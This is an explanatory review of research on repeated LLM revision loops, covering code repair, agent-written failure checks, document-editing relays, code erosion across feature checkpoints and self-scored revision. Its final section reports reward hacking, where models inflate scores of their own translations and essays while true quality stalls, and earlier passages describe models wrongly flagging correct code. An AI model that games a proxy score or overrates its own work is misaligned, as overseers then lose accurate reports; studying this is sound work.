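Models can still mistake correct code for faulty code when they are told what the program should do. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a description of each task and either a correct or a faulty program. The models could not run the code. They frequently rejected correct programs, more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. A bug-fixing prompt typically asks for a fix too, so it may encourage the false alarms that keep the loop running.

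A different kind of experiment found the opposite error. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied programs that AI agents write but that run without a model. The programs played arcade games, managed the capacity of an online service or compiled a daily report. Over several rounds, the agents improved the programs and added checks meant to detect when something the program relied on no longer held. The researchers then changed the environment and counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original score.

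The main agent was Codex, running on gpt-6.1-sol. Its checks missed 52 percent of failures in the games Seaquest and 55 percent in Kangaroo, 64 percent in the online service and 89 percent in the daily reports. In the fifth setting, a survival game called Craftax, they caught all eight failures. But when the researchers called Codex back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures the checks had missed, and all 92 missed failures across the online service and the daily reports.

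One Seaquest program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away from the player's submarine. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check never ran, and rescues fell to zero without triggering an alarm.

The two errors have different causes. In a bug-fixing loop, the model is prompted to find bugs in every turn and judges code by reading it, without being able to observe its behaviour, so it reports bugs too readily. In the running programs, the agent writes its checks in advance, so they miss failures that affect something they do not measure. Making the alarm more sensitive did not help, because no threshold on how often a check was contradicted gave a useful warning. But when Cao and colleagues added 32 randomly chosen statistics to the checks, the share of missed failures fell to 4 percent in both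 Seaquest and the online service.

Measuring everything can bring back false alarms. When Codex was told to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8 percent of normal episodes. It did much better when told that only a broken check would call it back. New Seaquest programs then checked whether rescues were still happening. They missed 6 percent of failures instead of 69 and raised an alarm in 10 percent of normal episodes. Three open-weight models given the same explanation for the daily-report programs still missed between 84 and 100 percent of failures.

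These results have wide margins of error, because few programs outside Seaquest had checks, and five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures. A much simpler check, which raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number, also worked well where the program could detect its own successes. It missed between 7 and 9 percent of failures in the first three settings. A test plays a similar role in a bug-fixing loop, because it shows whether the program works instead of relying on a model's opinion of the code.

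### What a failing test changes

Several 2026 experiments gave the model test results between repair attempts. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts, and all seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on one set of programming problems and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on another. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports gains for all four models it tested on 32 especially hard problems.

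Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran six repair workflows for up to ten steps with Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4o-mini. The first three or four repairs produced most of the improvement, and gains were close to zero after the fifth to seventh. These loops stop revising a program once it passes its checks, so a long plateau mainly shows that the remaining failures are hard to fix, not that the successful programs would survive further revision.

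Test results carry little information, which helps explain the plateau. Adnan and Kuhn point out that a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit. If there are 1,000 equally likely repairs, identifying the right one takes about 10 bits, and learning that one repair failed removes only about 0.0014 bits of uncertainty. A visible failing input provides more information, and a trace, which lists the values of the program's variables as it runs, can provide even more.

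The test used four Qwen2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on problems that five ordinary repair attempts had failed to solve. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, the models had resubmitted the same program in 28 percent of those attempts, even after being told it had failed. With a trace, this fell to 8 percent. The traces led to 299 repairs out of 1,014, compared with 227 from the same number of fresh attempts. On competition problems in LiveCodeBench, fresh attempts did slightly better, solving 29 problems compared with 22 with traces.

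For very small models, test results may only offset the harm of seeing a failed draft. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 model-problem pairs on which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Fresh attempts solved 26 of them, while attempts that included the failed code alone solved 8. Adding facts from the test run to the failed code raised that to 26. İşcan's follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (2026), did not find that error patterns learned from earlier failures worked better than a prompt with the same layout and no useful content.

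### Tests as a stopping rule

A loop that receives test results can still break a correct program if it keeps revising. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, forced Qwen2.5-7B to revise 30 faulty programs three times each, with five runs for each type of feedback. When the model saw a report on the current program's visible test failures, 82.0 percent of runs had a correct program after the first revision, 67.3 percent after the second and 69.3 percent after the third. The share of runs that had produced a correct program at least once rose from 82.0 to 85.3 percent over the same revisions, so an experiment that counted any correct version as a success would have shown improvement.

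Gao and colleagues then compared different types of feedback on the same programs. For each of 27 tasks, they took one wrong and one correct version and had the model revise each once per run, with five runs per condition. The model could return the program unchanged. The table shows how often the model repaired the wrong programs and how often it broke the correct ones, out of 135 runs each.

| Feedback | Repaired, 7B | Spoiled, 7B | Repaired, 14B | Spoiled, 14B |
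|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test result | 97 | 0 | 126 | 10 |
| Pass or fail | 105 | 0 | 115 | 4 |
| Report on the current program | 113 | 5 | 120 | 4 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 105 | 2 | 119 | 17 |
| Report on an earlier, wrong version | not tested | 12 | not tested | 34 |

Current test results did not consistently increase repairs, since the 14-billion-parameter model repaired most programs without test results. That model broke 34 correct programs when given an outdated report, compared with 4 when given a current one. In one case, an outdated report led the smaller model to restore a bug that an earlier revision had fixed in a simple cipher. Irrelevant text also did some damage, so the outdated facts account for only part of the harm.

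The five programs that the smaller model spoiled with a current report were scored as broken because the model replied only that it was done, without repeating the code.

Gao and colleagues compared stopping rules by applying them to the recorded runs from the first experiment. When the model's own declaration ended the loop, 29.5 percent of the accepted programs were wrong. When the program also had to pass the visible tests, only 2.4 percent were wrong, and the share of all runs that ended with an accepted, correct program rose from 70.3 to 77.8 percent. No wrong programs passed a separate set of tests that the model never saw, but with only 30 tasks, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5 percent.

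When run live, the procedure rejected any revision that failed those separate tests and kept the last version that had passed. It broke none of the programs that started out correct, compared with 13 out of 135 without the rule. But it also repaired fewer of the wrong programs, 93 out of 135 instead of 100.

Results on real software were much less encouraging. Gao and colleagues gave four models 24 historical bugs from nine Python projects and ran each model 288 times. Only 4 to 12 of each model's runs ended with an accepted repair. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the procedure with test-based approval accepted nine repairs, six of which were wrong.

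## A hundred edits to the same document, and code extended step by step

In each cycle of the loops in this section, the model carries out a new instruction on a document or program it has already worked on. It is not asked to find its own errors, but these loops are relevant because they include some of the longest measured runs of cumulative revision.

### Edits that can be undone

Laban and colleagues' benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers text files from 52 professional fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and crystal structures. Each of its 310 test cases has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and five to ten editing tasks. Each task consists of two instructions, and the second reverses the first. For the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, the first instruction in one task is to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and the second is to merge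 those files into a single ledger in date order.

A model that makes no mistakes will end this round trip with the ledger it started from. The original document therefore serves as the answer key, and nobody has to write a correct version of the split files. If s is the original, M is the model, and a and b are the two instructions, then

t = M(s, a)

r = M(t, b)

score = 100 × similarity(s, r)

Since a perfect round trip restores the document, an experimenter can chain many round trips into a relay and compare each result with the original. The main experiment used ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and rotated through each document's tasks. Each interaction was a new session containing only the instruction, the current files and some irrelevant ones. The relay is therefore a memoryless loop, and the model cannot consult the original to restore lost content.

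Some edits destroy information even when the model does them well. Sorting the sections of a report erases their original order, so the instruction also requires the model to record that order in a separate file. Other edits, such as improving the style of a text, have no inverse, so a relay can't test them. Many of the instructions that people use in self-correction loops are of this kind.

The similarity score must stay the same after harmless changes but drop after serious ones, even small ones. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each field that extracts a document's content and compares it item by item. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it. They also tried GPT-5.4 as a judge. When the two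 documents were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

A model could get a perfect score by ignoring both instructions. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits. The models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8 percent of them, and only part in 16.7 percent. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. A score also can't show whether the first or the second edit caused the damage.

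### Nineteen models over 20 interactions

Every model lost content, about half on average. The table shows the scores of eight models and the share of relays in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 | After 10 | After 20 | Relays with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
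| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 80.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98 after 20 interactions. Laban and colleagues chose that score as the threshold for considering a model ready for unsupervised work. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

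GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were 0.4 points apart after one round trip and 15.8 points apart after ten. Checking for severe errors in the first round trip would not have helped predict this, because GPT-5 looked slightly safer, with 14.9 percent of its relays losing 10 points or more, compared with 18.5 percent of Kimi's. Mistral Large 3 also lost an early 6.4-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash.

Short tests are still somewhat useful. The same five models scored highest after two interactions and after twenty. One round trip was enough to tell GPT-5.4 from GPT-4o, but not to rank models whose early scores were close.

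All of these models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later. The absolute losses are a poor guide to current models, but the way losses accumulate may change less.

### A few large losses

GPT-5.4's average score falls smoothly, from 94.3 to 89.3, 85.4, 82.0 and so on, but scores in individual relays drop suddenly. The model restores the document almost perfectly in many round trips, then loses 10 to 30 points or more in one. Laban and colleagues call a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points a critical failure. These failures account for 81 percent of GPT-5.4's total losses and 83 to 97 percent of the other models'.

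GPT-5.4's average score of 71.5 is a poor guide to how a single relay will end. About 45 percent of its relays had no critical failure in 20 interactions. In the other 55 percent, critical failures lowered the score by about 48 points per relay. Small errors lowered it by only about 6 points on average across all relays. A user is therefore likely to get either a document in fairly good condition or one that has lost around half its score.

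The kind of damage also changed as models improved. Missing content made up 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the rest was content that was present but wrong. A user may notice that a ledger has shrunk by a third, but altered amounts in a ledger of the right length are much harder to spot.

### Why constant compounding predicts too much loss

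Since each round trip starts from the result of the last, it's tempting to forecast a long relay from the first step. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3 percent after one round trip. If it kept the same share of the remainder each time, then after ten it would have

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

or 56 percent. It actually scored 71.5. The successive round trips cost 5.7, 5.3, 4.4, 4.0, 3.2, 3.8, 2.4, 2.0, 1.4 and 0.8 percent of the score that remained, so the rate of loss fell almost throughout.

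Differences between documents probably explain part of this. Suppose half the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 11.4 percent of what remains in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3, as observed, but after ten it is 65, not 56. If only a fifth of the documents account for the same initial loss, the average after ten is 81. The average falls more slowly because the losses are concentrated in fragile documents, which soon have little left to lose.

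The critical failures fit this explanation. In the first round trip, 13.9 percent of GPT-5.4's relays had a critical failure. If every relay faced that risk in every round trip, 78 percent would have had at least one by the tenth, but only 55 percent did. Laban and colleagues also found large differences in difficulty. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 on science and engineering documents and 89.9 on everyday ones such as recipes. Tasks that required one kind of operation averaged 94.0, and tasks that combined five averaged 82.6.

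Repetition explains some of the rest, because many documents had fewer than ten editing tasks and the later round trips often repeated earlier ones. In a separate experiment on one document per field, Laban and colleagues repeated a single task throughout the relay. GPT-5.4 scored 94.0 after the first round trip and 87.1 after the tenth, compared with 66.9 when the tasks varied. If every round trip had lost the same proportion as the first, the score would have fallen to 54. Once a model has put a document into a form that survives a particular edit, repeating the edit apparently does little further harm, much as repeated paraphrasing settles on certain phrasings.

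But repetition can't be the whole explanation. Every document had at least five tasks, so no task was repeated in the first five round trips, yet GPT-5.4's rate of loss had already fallen from 5.7 to 3.2 percent by the fifth.

Later edits also occasionally repaired earlier damage. The drops in GPT-5.4's relays add up to 32.7 points on average, but the net fall was only 28.5, so the model regained about 4 points. Those 4 points explain a small part of the 15-point gap between the forecast and the result.

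A forecast from the first step therefore overstates the average loss here. It also wrongly suggests that every document will degrade at a similar rate, when nearly half of them had no critical failure.

### A hundred interactions

Laban and colleagues extended the relay to 50 round trips, or 100 interactions, for four GPT models. GPT-5.4 scored 72.9 after 20 interactions, 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100. GPT-4.1, the weakest of the four, fell from 49.3 after 20 interactions to 33.3 after 100.

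The losses slowed but didn't stop. GPT-5.4 lost 13.5 points between interactions 10 and 50, and 7.5 between 50 and 100. It lost less than a point between 60 and 80, which could have looked like a plateau if the experiment had ended at 80. It then lost another 3.3 points by interaction 100.

The extended relay added no new tasks, so GPT-5.4 did each edit at least five times. Varied tasks cause more damage than repeated ones, so a hundred different edits would probably have damaged the document more. The continued decline shows that a model can make new mistakes in an edit it has already completed several times.

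### Longer documents, irrelevant files and tools

Document length mattered more as the interactions accumulated. Laban and colleagues cut long documents from five fields down to several sizes and tested GPT-5.4 on each. After two interactions, it scored 97.3 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on those of about 10,000. After twenty, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. They estimate that each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by 0.7 points after one round trip and by 3.6 points after ten.

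The penalty for extra length grew about fivefold while the number of round trips grew tenfold, so the damage accumulated without speeding up. This is milder than the snowballing effect they describe. The estimates are also noisy because they cover only five fields. After two interactions, for example, the 6,000-token documents scored higher than the 1,000-token ones.

Unneeded files had a similar delayed effect. The main experiment included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the model didn't need, such as an expenses policy alongside the ledger. Without this extra material, GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points higher after two interactions and 6.3 points higher after twenty.

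Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a simple harness, software that let them read files, write files and run code. All four scored lower with these tools than when they wrote out the new documents directly, by about 6 points on average. GPT-5.2 lost the least, falling from 66.1 to 63.4, and GPT-4.1 lost the most, falling from 49.5 to 40.4. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

This result drew the sharpest objections. In an online discussion of the paper by Laban and colleagues, the software developer Simon Willison argued that reading a whole file and writing it back is just copying the document through the model with an extra step. A commenter on the forum Hacker News argued that coding agents search for a passage and change only that, so the experiment does not represent how people use them.

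The objection is fair for the main experiment, since a model that regenerates 5,000 tokens could change something at any of them. It applies less well to the tool experiment, because the models could have used code to make small replacements. GPT-5.4 chose code alone for 45 percent of its edits. Small edits also aren't always safer, since in the bug-fixing loops of Wang-Lin and colleagues, models that replaced one passage at a time broke correct programs more often than models that rewrote the whole file. A harness with good search-and-replace tools might still do much better on documents, but that needs a separate test.

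Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* accepts part of the criticism. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says that the harness does not represent production systems. It also says that verification loops and specialised tools can reduce the losses, but gives no measurements. The benefit of verification would depend heavily on what does the checking. A program that compares the ledger's total before and after an edit provides outside feedback, whereas a model that rereads its own ledger has none, like the models that reported bugs in working code.

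### Programs that grow one feature at a time

A relay always returns to its starting point, which makes it easy to score but unlike most real work. Software usually grows, and early decisions about its structure can make later features easy or hard to add. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own code.

The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one it receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation, so the folder of code is the only state the loop carries forward.

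In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version finds text in Python files. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++, the third must match the structure of code as well as its text, the fourth must fix what it finds, and the fifth must support three more languages. If the agent scatters Python-specific logic through the first version, it will have to rewrite much of that code for the second version and again for the fifth.

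The specifications describe only the program's external behavior. They do not prescribe its functions or files, so that the agent makes the structural decisions. The tests are hidden, so the agent gets examples but no test results.

### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measured correctness separately from two aspects of code quality. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), a standard count of the independent paths through a function, which goes up with every "if" or loop. Each function has a mass:

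mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a CC of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and each small one has a mass of 12, so erosion is 200/320, or 0.63. If the agent adds a feature by putting ten more branches and 44 more lines into the large function, its mass rises to 360 and erosion rises to 0.75. If the agent puts the feature into new small functions instead, erosion falls.

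The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

Across 15 models, erosion increased in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In a program for managing computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines, and the agent had replaced the library with hand-written code that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

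For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, while the human projects averaged 0.34 and 0.19. Erosion rose by 0.026 per checkpoint for the agents and by 0.005 per sampled revision for the human projects.

The difference in level is clearer than the difference in speed, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while the human revisions come from projects of up to 2 million lines, where a single change barely changes an average. Erosion also rose in 53 percent of the human projects whose growth the researchers could measure.

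### Did the programs stop working?

No agent completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8 percent). This standard is severe because tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so an agent that misreads one detail at the second checkpoint and never fixes it fails all the later ones too. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the tests for the newest feature, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent of checkpoints. It passed 66.8 percent when they counted only the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows.

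As the programs grew, the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests, averaged over the models, fell from 64.6 percent at the start to 35.5 percent at the end, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The agents' own earlier code could be causing the decline, or the later features may simply be harder. To separate these causes, an experimenter could give an agent well-structured code at the last checkpoint and see whether it does better than an agent working on its own code. SlopCodeBench doesn't include this comparison because it is designed to make agents build on their own earlier decisions.

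The link between messy code and failure is also weak. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02). The number of lines of code better predicted both the next pass rate (−0.21) and the next checkpoint's cost (0.50, compared with 0.17 for erosion). Rising erosion is therefore degradation by the standard of tidy code, but the experiment does not show that it made the programs fail. Each problem has at most eight checkpoints, so the experiment could not detect harm that takes dozens of changes to appear.

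### What better prompts changed

The standard prompt contained only instructions to implement the specification and keep track of software dependencies. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives with three GPT models. An "anti-slop" prompt listed faults to avoid, including very large functions, heavy nesting and variables used only once. A "plan-first" prompt had the agent plan, write a simple solution and then tidy it.

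With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but it passed every test at only 18 checkpoints, down from 29. GPT-5.4 improved by similar amounts on both quality measures and fully passed three fewer checkpoints, while GPT-5.3 Codex improved without losing any. The plan-first prompt improved quality less and lowered the strict pass rate of all three models.

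Most of the improvement was in the agents' first versions, which were cleaner but then deteriorated at about the usual rate. The one exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code ended up cleaner than it began. The quality gains should also be discounted somewhat, because the prompt listed several of the faults that the two measures count. An agent that avoids those faults will score better even if its code is no easier to extend.

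Of the three prompts, the plan-first prompt is closest to self-correction, since its last step is to rework the code. It didn't stop the deterioration, but it included only one round of tidying at each checkpoint, alongside a new feature. A loop that did nothing but tidy might behave more like the refactoring runs of Peitek and colleagues, where changes became rarer.

### Scores of later models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* is a public leaderboard for the same 196 checkpoints. In late November 2026 it included several newer models, though not the latest versions. The table compares some of them with two models from the original study. The first three results columns give the share of checkpoints each model passed.

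| Model and reasoning effort | All tests | Tests for the new feature | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
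| GLM 5.3, extra high | 12.2% | 24.0% | 66.3% | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Progress on the strict standard has been slow. GPT-6 Astra passed all tests at 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. Its code was also much less verbose, with a verbosity score of 0.16, below the human projects' average of 0.19. But its complexity was more concentrated than GPT-5.5's, so verbosity and concentrated complexity do not necessarily improve together. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5.5's code cleaner but not more correct, and raised the cost per checkpoint from $0.99 to $4.17.

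These scores are averages over all checkpoints. A model that starts with clean code and lets it deteriorate can have the same average as one that starts with worse code and keeps it steady, so the leaderboard can't show whether the newer models drift more slowly.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* describes a smaller test in which Horthy, who runs a company that sells tools for supervising coding agents, tried newer models on six of the problems, with 30 checkpoints in total. Fable and Sol each passed all tests at ten checkpoints, and two runs of Kimi K3 did so at eight and seven. Every model accumulated defects as the problems went on. Horthy considers the sample too small to rank the models. The top pass rate, 33 percent, was about twice the best on the full benchmark, which suggests that these six problems were easier than most.

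## Revisions scored by the model itself: quality, toxicity and bias

A program can compare a ledger with the original or run a codebase's tests, but no such check exists for whether an essay has become more vivid. Loops that revise such work often have the model rate its own revisions or use an automatic tool to measure one property, such as how offensive the text is. Repeated revision can then raise the score without improving the work, which researchers call reward hacking. When the score stops rising, the work may still have faults that the score doesn't measure.

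### Detoxification over ten rounds

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied loops whose instructions state a general aim without identifying any fault. In one task, the model completes a sentence whose opening invites offensive language. In each later round, the researchers ask it to evaluate the toxicity of its last completion and write a less toxic one, with the earlier completions still in context. Perspective API, an automated tool, scores the toxicity, so the model isn't grading itself, but the loop is still directed at a proxy.

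The study covered six tasks. Two of them, detoxification and writing a sentence that includes a given set of concepts, ran for ten rounds. The other four ran for five rounds: avoiding social stereotypes, recognising harmful responses, answering questions about images, and locating objects in images. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, did the text tasks, and GPT-4 did the image tasks.

Scores improved in all six tasks and then levelled off, typically after the first round on the multiple-choice tasks and after about six rounds on detoxification.

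To explain this, Liu and colleagues propose that each instruction activates a "moral concept" inside the model, which makes the model less uncertain about what to write, so its outputs vary less and the score settles. To measure the concept, they trained a simple classifier on toxic and harmless comments and used it to find a direction in the space of Zephyr's activations, much as Wang-Lin and colleagues did for "buggy" code. The activations' similarity to this direction levelled off over the rounds. Uncertainty fell, as measured by how much the model's possible answers differed in meaning.

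They then tested whether the concept and uncertainty were linked. For each of 2,000 prompts, they picked two rounds and used the change in the concept to predict whether uncertainty had fallen. The predictions were right 83 percent of the time on held-out prompts. This accuracy means little without the base rate. If uncertainty fell in 80 percent of the pairs, always predicting a fall would do almost as well. Both also change over the rounds, so they could be correlated without one causing the other.

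### Why a level score is not a guarantee

Liu and colleagues' runs are too short to support their conclusion that self-correction "offers convergence guarantees" across a variety of tasks. If detoxification settles at round six, a ten-round run leaves only four more rounds to observe whether it stays stable. In Laban and colleagues' document-editing relays, GPT-5.4 appeared to plateau for 20 interactions before the losses resumed.

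Another problem with the stereotype task is that Liu and colleagues used only benchmark questions whose context doesn't contain the answer. For example, a passage might mention a surgeon and a nurse without indicating which of them was rude, and then ask which one was. The right answer is always that we can't tell, so a model that says this every time gets a perfect score and has nothing left to correct. The benchmark also has questions whose context does contain the answer, and these would have shown whether the loop was making the model less biased or just more evasive.

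The instructions for this task also told the model to keep its answer if it was very confident that the answer was unbiased, which favours stability whether or not the answer is right.

The detoxification experiments lack a control loop that only rephrases. Toxicity also fell in Perez and colleagues' retelling chains, so some of the improvement that Liu and colleagues attribute to moral instructions may come from rewriting alone. The toxicity score doesn't measure whether a completion still fits its opening, so a bland or irrelevant sentence can score very well.

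In one experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the usual instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8 with one that asked for a more toxic completion. The internal measure moved towards toxicity immediately, even after several rounds of moral instructions. Their results show that the activated concept keeps its direction only while every instruction points the same way, although they call it "irreversible".

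*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) suggests why the effect might be fragile. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that moral self-correction relies on shortcuts in the phrasing of the training data, and that models can recognise that an output is immoral but struggle to identify what makes it so.

### Models that overrate their own revisions

When the model also does the scoring, its errors of judgement affect which revisions survive. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far six models overrated their own work over ten rounds of revision. They defined self-bias as

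bias = average of (model's score − true score)

One task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. In each round the model received only the latest translation and the feedback on it, and it kept a revision only if the score it assigned rose.

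Bias grew in all six models. For most of the experiment, the "true" score came from BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 examples from the first and last versions of three models' Yoruba translations. The table shows the bias measured with those human scores.

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
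| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any model's translations, so the gap grew because the models gave them increasingly high scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo started near the maximum bias of 25, giving almost perfect scores to very poor translations, so its small increase doesn't show that it resisted the effect.

In one example, the correct translation is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4's first attempt was "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which both GPT-4 and the human scored −11. Two revisions later, it was "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human still scored it −11, but GPT-4 now scored it 0.

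Some of this growth would occur even with an unbiased judge. Suppose a translation's quality never changes, and the model's scores are right on average but vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the model keeps a revision only when the score rises, then after ten revisions the surviving version has the highest of 11 scores, which will be about 4.8 points too high on average.

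Another of Xu and colleagues' experiments shows how strong this selection effect can be. Three open-weight models wrote several translations of each sentence, without revising them, and picked the one they scored highest. As the number of translations increased from 1 to 32, Llama-2-7B's bias rose from 8.8 to 20.9 points and Mixtral's from 12.4 to 18.5. Scoring the selected version again in a new session would show how much of the inflation was luck.

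Bias can also grow while the work improves. When asked to include about 30 given concepts in a text, GPT-3.5 Turbo covered every concept in about 2 percent of its first attempts and about 20 percent by the fifth round. Its own estimate rose much faster, and the real gains stopped at around that point. Liu and colleagues used the same task, so their results may have plateaued because Zephyr was no longer detecting missing concepts, not because few were missing.

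The revised translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini steadily improved on an automatic measure of fluency and understandability, but not in accuracy. To test whether models prefer their own style, Xu and colleagues had all three paraphrase translations by another system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. The paraphrased versions were less accurate, but all three models scored them more generously relative to their true quality.

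### A judge that has seen the earlier drafts

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a model's scores with those of human readers as the model revised 23 personal essays for college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, and the author then rewrote it. Both roles received the same scoring guide, which covered grammar, depth of ideas, vivid detail and style.

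Three human annotators scored each version of an essay with the same guide. No annotator read two versions of the same essay, so they couldn't tell whether a text was an early or a late draft. Pan and colleagues also used an "offline" judge, which was the same model scoring each version without seeing the earlier ones. Its scores had no effect on the revisions.

The GPT-3.5 judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the humans' and stayed high, while the humans' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the end.

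The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores, so GPT-3.5 could assess these essays about as well as people did when it saw them one at a time. The score inflation therefore arose inside the loop.

Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The judge's scores diverged from human scores when both roles saw one earlier round, and diverged more when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

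They suggest that author and judge, being the same model, share weaknesses and drift towards essays that exploit them. But the offline judge was also the same model, and it did not inflate its scores. A simpler explanation is that seeing the earlier drafts primes the judge to rate each revision higher. That doesn't fit all the results either, since a judge that saw one earlier round inflated its scores when the author saw one round but not when the author saw three. With only 23 essays per condition, some of this pattern may be due to chance.

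*MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system for writing market research reports, raises the same worry about expectations. However, a model that compared the system's reports without being told their order still preferred the later ones.

### Self-favouring in later experiments

Newer studies suggest that models' preference for their own text is not the main problem. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters. For each of 85 drafts that broke an instruction, they found an edit that fixed the fault without breaking anything else. They offered each edit to the model that had written the draft, within the same conversation, and to a different model.

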